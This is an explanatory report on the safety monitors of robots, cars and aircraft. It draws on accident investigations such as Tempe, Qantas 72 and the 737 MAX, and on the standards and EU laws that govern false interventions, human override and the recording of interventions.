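| Tempe | Recognised the danger late, then held back the brakes | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver | The driving software should not be able to switch off an independent monitor |
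| San Francisco | Stopped correctly, then moved off | A few seconds | A person or second system should have to release the stop |
| Qantas 72 | Wrong | Under 2 seconds per command | The crew should be able to identify and isolate the faulty unit |
| 737 MAX | Wrong repeatedly | Minutes | Pilots need an easier and more complete override |
| Überlingen | Gave instructions that would have separated the aircraft | 36 seconds | Crews should follow the monitor over the controller |

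The main difference between the 737 MAX and Überlingen is how much the person overriding the software knew. The 737 pilots could tell the nose was dropping when they did not want it to. The controller at Zurich had outdated information, and BFU says he could not have seen on his radar that the Boeing was descending until 20 seconds before the collision. An override is more useful when the person has information that the software lacks, as a worker standing next to a stopped robot often does.

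Whether an override helps also depends on whether the wrong intervention persists. An override could not have prevented the Qantas aircraft's first drop, but it could have ended the 737s' repeated commands if the crews had been able to use it in time. Similarly, no operator can cancel a robot arm's jerk that lasts a fifth of a second, but switching off a faulty sensor may prevent the next one, provided the arm then stops or moves slowly enough to be safe without that sensor.

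In Tempe, another program overrode the monitor for the whole journey. As with the bypassed light barriers in the German factory survey, people had disabled a working safeguard because it interfered with the task. After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency, which removed the interference and made the bypass unnecessary. The accident also shows the risk of relying on a person to replace a disabled monitor. According to the NTSB, people become less likely to notice a system's failures as those failures become rarer.

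Each remedy can cause new errors. Ending Uber's delay would probably cause more needless braking, and keeping a taxi stopped after a collision may leave it blocking other traffic. Pilots told always to obey TCAS will follow it on the rare occasions when it is wrong. An investigation can show that a change would have prevented one accident, but engineers need to know how often the opposite error occurs to judge whether the change would reduce harm overall.

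### Why investigated accidents overstate failure

Investigators normally start work after people have died or nearly died, so their reports contain many failures and few successes. Suppose a monitor handles 990 of 1,000 real emergencies correctly and fails in the other 10. If every failure leads to a published report but only one success in 100 does, there will be about 10 reports of each kind. Judging by the reports alone, the monitor would seem to fail half the time, although it fails in only 1 per cent of emergencies.

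The Lion Air case shows how easily a crew's successful recovery can be left out of the record. On the flight before the accident, the aircraft's crew had similar problems and landed safely, according to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). They left an incomplete entry in the fault records, and nobody repaired the aircraft. If the next crew had also coped, the false commands might never have led to a public investigation.

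Comparing accidents with total hours flown can correct part of this bias. The ATSB found that the Qantas accident was the only known case of the software flaw affecting an A330 or A340's flight path in over 28 million flight hours. Based on that one case, the true rate could be as high as about one in 6 million hours, at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is still very rare. The measuring unit's fault had occurred three times in over 128 million hours of operation, and only one led to a sudden drop. Neither figure includes the flights on which the same protection may have prevented a stall.

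The bias can also hide false interventions. The ATSB found that at least 60 passengers on the Qantas flight were seated without their seat belts fastened, and that injuries were more frequent and more severe among people who were not strapped in. If everyone had been strapped in, the same false command might have caused few injuries and attracted much less attention. Most harmless mistakes never reach an investigator, just as drivers seldom report a brief false braking by AEB.

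Accident reports therefore cannot show how often monitors fail, or whether missed interventions are more common than false ones. They are much more useful for identifying unexpected ways that monitors fail. Airbus's engineers would have had to test two spikes exactly 1.2 seconds apart to find their error, and Uber's would have had to test an object whose classification kept changing as it crossed the road. Developers can add such cases to their simulations without waiting to learn how common they are.

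Investigations of near misses, such as the Swiss one at Bern, cover cases in which nobody was hurt, but they leave out encounters in which both crews obeyed TCAS and passed at a safe distance. To include these, aircraft operators would have to record every TCAS instruction and how the pilots responded. Robot operators could similarly log every stop and override, including those that seem too trivial to report.

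## What standards and laws require of accuracy tests and human override

Accident reports cannot show how often monitors intervene wrongly, but regulators could require manufacturers to measure it. The main standards for robots focus on how often a protective function fails to act. The rules for cars also limit needless braking, but their tests omit many situations in which drivers report it. Most rules make it easy for a person to stop a machine and harder to override its monitor to keep it moving.

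### How ISO 13849 rates a protective function

ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, applies to functions such as the warehouse robot's protective stop. The designer considers how serious an injury could be, how often people come near the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. These factors determine which of five performance levels the function must reach.

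| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | Below 10<sup>-7</sup> | Over 10 million hours |

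MiR's figure for the function that selects the protective field, 4.01 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, falls in level d. Designers calculate such figures from the expected life of each component, the share of faults that self-tests detect, the number of independent channels, and precautions against faults that disable both channels at once.

This measure counts only failures that leave people unprotected. A scanner output stuck at "clear" is a dangerous failure because the robot drives on. If the output sticks at "obstacle", the robot stops, so the fault doesn't count. Nor does it count as a failure when a working scanner mistakes a strip of plastic for a leg. Designers often reach the higher levels with two channels, either of which can stop the robot. As the earlier calculations showed, this reduces misses but can nearly double false alarms.

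This priority is reasonable for a machine that is safe at rest, but it overlooks how people respond to needless stops. If staff bypass the protective stop for one hour in every 1,000, people are unprotected 0.1 per cent of the time. Hardware failures at MiR's rate would leave them unprotected for the same share of the time only if each failure went unnoticed for about 2,500 hours.

The rate also leaves out mistakes in perception. Suppose a person steps into the robot's path once every 100 hours and a neural network misses 1 per cent of them. The network then misses one person every 10,000 hours, or 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour, which is 100 times the upper limit of level d. To get below the limit, it would have to miss fewer than one person in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

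ISO 13849 provides no method for rating a learned component in this way. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, discourages using artificial intelligence to correct faults, except at the lowest of its four safety levels. A developer can avoid the problem by using the learned program as the primary controller, outside the rated function, and building the monitor from conventional parts.

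### Who may stop a robot and who may restart it

Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to trigger the emergency stop. The stop must work at all times and take priority over every other function, but it must not interfere with other safeguards or with freeing a trapped person. The standard does not restrict its use to trained staff. Someone must release the stop by hand at the device used to trigger it, and the release must not set the machine moving, only allow a separate start command. A learned planner therefore cannot undo the stop, even if it classifies the stop as a mistake.

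The standard treats the emergency stop as an addition to automatic safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot rely on an emergency stop button in place of the protective stop. Doing so would repeat Uber's reliance on one distracted operator.

ISO 13849 has similar rules for a manual reset after a protective stop. The reset control must be outside the danger zone, with a clear view of it, and must work only when all the safeguards are working. The standard also allows muting, in which the control system briefly suspends a safeguard, for instance while a pallet passes through a light barrier. Muting is a lawful override of one system by another, provided it exposes nobody to danger. Uber kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking off for the whole journey, which would not have met that condition.

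The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for individual safety functions, whereas the 2011 edition mostly applied one default, performance level d. It also lets technicians work near a moving robot in a manual mode that limits its speed to 250 millimetres per second. The technician holds a three-position switch that allows movement when pressed halfway and stops the robot when released or clenched in fright. This mode is a safer way to find faults and set up the robot, two of the main reasons for bypassing safeguards in the German factory survey.

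Neither ISO 13850 nor ISO 10218 has a separate accuracy test for learned components. If a vision-language-action model controls an industrial arm, the manufacturer still has to provide the required limits on speed, force and space.

ASTM F3269, an American standard practice for run-time assurance in aircraft, allows a primary controller too complex for conventional verification, including a learned one, provided that a monitor and a recovery function keep the aircraft within defined limits. Developers must verify the monitor, the switching logic and the recovery function as rigorously as the danger requires. The standard does not set an acceptable rate of needless takeovers. The developers of Auto GCAS had to work out their own criterion, the 1.5 seconds of time available.

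### How regulators test cars for false braking

The US standard for AEB in cars, FMVSS 127, limits false braking. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car fails if its AEB adds 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 m/s², to the driver's braking in either of two scenarios. In the first, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay across trenches, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the second, the car passes at the same speed between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each scenario once without touching the brake and once with moderate braking that begins 1.1 seconds before the car reaches the plate or the vehicles.

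A car can brake needlessly and still pass, since braking at 0.24 g for two seconds stays under the braking limit but takes about 17 km/h off the car's speed. Passing also shows little about how often a car brakes falsely. A car that did so on half of all such drives would still have a 6 per cent chance of passing all four runs.

The test conditions also exclude some well-known triggers of false alerts. Testers may not drive under bridges, gantries or overhead signs, in rain or fog, or straight towards a low sun, and the car has to hold a nearly straight course. Regulators need controlled conditions to make tests repeatable, but this leaves a car's behaviour untested under overhead structures and in bends, which truck drivers and suppliers name among the causes of false alerts.

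*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which many countries outside the United States apply, has no such number in its original text. It requires AEB to avoid braking when the driver "would not recognise an impending collision". Like the criterion for Auto GCAS, this defines a false intervention by what a competent person would perceive. The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance in a list of scenarios.

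According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rule-making, Japan objected that the first scenarios came from the rule for heavy vehicles on highways and that nobody had checked whether they suited cars in towns. Amendments to improve the assessment of false reactions took effect in September 2021 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R152*).

| | UN Regulation 152, original text | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must respond to cars | 10 to 60 km/h | Above 10 and below 145 km/h |
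| Highest permitted impact speed when approaching a stationary car at 60 km/h | 35 km/h | No contact |
| Highest permitted impact speed when approaching a crossing pedestrian at 60 km/h | 45 km/h | No contact |
| Limit on false braking | Described in words, shown in listed scenarios | Less than 0.25 g of added braking in two scenes |
| Driver interrupts the braking | Must be possible | No rule |
| Driver switches AEB off | Allowed under conditions | Banned, with exceptions |

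Stricter rules on avoiding collisions make false braking harder to avoid. Seiniger (2021), in a presentation on the UN rules, explains that AEB cannot reliably determine what the driver intends, and that braking is safe once the driver can no longer steer clear. A driver who swerves at 7 m/s² takes about 0.76 seconds to move 2 metres sideways at any speed. With brakes that deliver 8 m/s², AEB must act 0.73 seconds before the predicted impact to stop from 42 km/h, but 1.39 seconds before to stop from 80 km/h, while the driver still has time to swerve.

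At 42 km/h, automatic emergency braking (AEB) can wait until the driver can no longer swerve around an obstacle and still stop in time. This is the highest speed at which the original UN text requires an unladen car to avoid a stationary one completely. FMVSS 127 requires the same at 80 km/h. At that speed, AEB has to start braking about 0.6 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve, so it will sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer around the obstacle.

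### Interrupting the brakes and switching them off

Seiniger explains that drivers can always overrule AEB because its prediction of a crash may be wrong. The UN regulation lets the driver interrupt the braking by any action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. Each manufacturer gives the testing body a list of the actions that interrupt braking in its cars.

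If a car has a switch for turning off automatic emergency braking (AEB), the driver needs at least two deliberate actions to use it and cannot do so above 10 km/h. A warning light stays on while AEB is off, and AEB comes back on when the driver next starts the car. According to the regulation's introduction, false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off.

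Drivers can also lose AEB by switching off another system, as the complaint about lane-keeping functions showed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a proposal for cars in which turning off stability control also disables AEB. Drivers would need two deliberate actions there too.

FMVSS 127 bans controls that leave automatic emergency braking (AEB) unable to meet the standard. It makes exceptions for police vehicles, towing, low-range four-wheel drive, and other systems that would interfere with AEB. Except in low-range off-road driving, AEB must return to its compliant setting each time the driver starts the car. The standard has no rule on whether AEB must stop braking when the driver steers or presses the accelerator. In its tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the collision warning, so the tests do not show what happens when a driver keeps pressing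 it.

American drivers whose cars keep braking for shadows will therefore be unable to turn off automatic emergency braking (AEB) permanently, and may be unable to cancel individual braking events either. The ban protects drivers who would turn AEB off in irritation and then need it. It also removes one reason for manufacturers to reduce false braking, because annoyed drivers can no longer disable AEB.

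Drivers' ability to override automatic braking also has limits. At a UN meeting in September 2025, France raised false braking and a fatal crash in Paris, and said that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the carmakers' association OICA replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator. It also questioned whether the emergency braking rules had caused the crash, since the car had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city. Accelerating helps only if the driver realises within about a second that they should press the accelerator while the car is braking. In the truck study, most false brakings were over before a driver could have reacted. The UN working party has approved a proposal by Germany and Japan for a group to revise the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS*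 (2026).

China's mandatory standard GB 44721, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a latched stop in cars that drive themselves, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. If the person in a partly automated car fails to take over when asked, the car must try to stop safely at the roadside. The person may still intervene, but automated driving can resume only after somebody restarts the powertrain.

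The car rules require track tests of the finished vehicle, so a learned component goes through the same tests as a conventional one. According to a UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated car systems do not keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that retrains a system has to validate the new version.

### The proposed delay in the United States

FMVSS 127 is law, but its main deadline of 1 September 2029 may move. On 24 November 2026, the regulator NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until 1 September 2031 and small ones until 1 September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes a notice of proposed rulemaking, open for comment for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, although its headline suggests the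 extension is settled. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* also presents the extension as settled.

NHTSA bases its case for the delay mainly on missed or late interventions. Early results from its tests of model-year 2025 cars suggest that current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. According to the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, manufacturers may be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some cars. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

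NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The Tesla and Daimler inquiries showed why complaint totals would be of little use. If manufacturers' cars already record AEB activations, NHTSA could use a reviewed sample of them, along with the hours driven with AEB on, to judge whether two scenarios on a test track predict how AEB behaves on ordinary roads.

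Before adopting the standard, NHTSA considered documentation or stored data as alternatives to the false-activation tests, according to the 2024 final rule on GovInfo. The adopted standard includes the tests and does not require data storage. Heavy trucks have no AEB mandate yet, and Land Line reports that work on one has stalled.

### Learning machines and human oversight in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers many robots. If a safety function relies on machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer cannot certify it without an examination by an independent assessment body. Manufacturers must also set limits for safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even during the learning phase.

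It is unclear whether the term "self-evolving" covers a neural network that the manufacturer trained and then froze. Such a network does not evolve in the workplace, but it can misjudge a scene just as badly as one that keeps learning. Manufacturers have an incentive to read the term narrowly because they may then avoid the outside assessment.

The regulation requires machines to log interventions in their software and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. "Intervention" here means somebody working on the software, not a monitor stopping a robot. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the control system must also record data on the safety-related decision-making of software that performs a safety function, and that data must be kept for one year. The stated purpose of both records is to demonstrate conformity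 when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, and stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

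When the AI system is a robot's primary controller, these powers all add to the monitor's protection, whether the overseer disregards the controller or stops the robot. They conflict when the AI system is the monitor itself, because reversing its output could mean that the robot drives on towards a person. The Act requires oversight measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate to the risk, so a manufacturer could argue that the operator should be able to reset a stop but not to force a command through. The article sets no target for how often the system or its overseer must be right.

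Article 14 applies to a robot only if its AI system counts as high-risk, either because it has a use listed in the Act or because it serves as a safety component in certain products that need outside assessment. Cars and aircraft come under their own EU laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change in July 2026.

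### Contesting an intervention afterwards

Suppose a passenger breaks her wrist when a driverless shuttle brakes for a shadow. The technical standards give her no procedure for proving that the braking was needless, because they set requirements for designers and manufacturers. She can complain to a regulator, and enough complaints may lead to an inquiry or a recall, but the regulator would examine the product and not decide her case.

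The AI Act goes slightly further. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only if an organisation used a listed high-risk system and the decision had legal or similarly serious effects. A shuttle's braking is unlikely to qualify. The Machinery Regulation provides a robot's records for authorities and does not give an injured worker access to them.

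A court offers a better route to the manufacturer's evidence. For products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, the new Product Liability Directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose it once an injured person presents a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive covers injury and damage to property, so a courier who only loses working time because of a robot's false stops has no claim under it.

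Even this route depends on data that may no longer exist. An injured person generally has three years to sue, but the Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be kept for at least one year, and the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The simplest remedy would be a duty to preserve the records as soon as anyone reports an injury or disputes an intervention.

A further problem is that cars' crash recorders do not capture most false braking. UN Regulation 160 sets the usual trigger at a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, but braking at 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can, changes the speed by only 5.4 km/h in that time. Unless another vehicle hits the car, the recorder may keep nothing. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposals on trigger sensitivity and recorded data, and Japan's position that new requirements should start from a clearly identified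 problem, of which false braking without a crash would be a good example.

A person contesting a robot's stop would need the kind of record already described for emergency braking, along with the command the monitor blocked, the rule or score that triggered the stop, and the threshold in force. If somebody cancelled or reset the stop, the log should show who did it, when, and what their screen showed. An expert could then rerun the scene without the intervention.

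Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. A robot that stops ten times a day and saves 30 seconds of data each time, at one megabyte per second, would fill about 110 gigabytes a year. Missed interventions are harder to capture, since nothing triggers the recording. The robot would have to keep a rolling record and save it after an impact, an emergency stop or a request from a bystander. Cameras that record continuously also film passers-by, so the law would have to settle who may see the recordings and when the operator must delete them.
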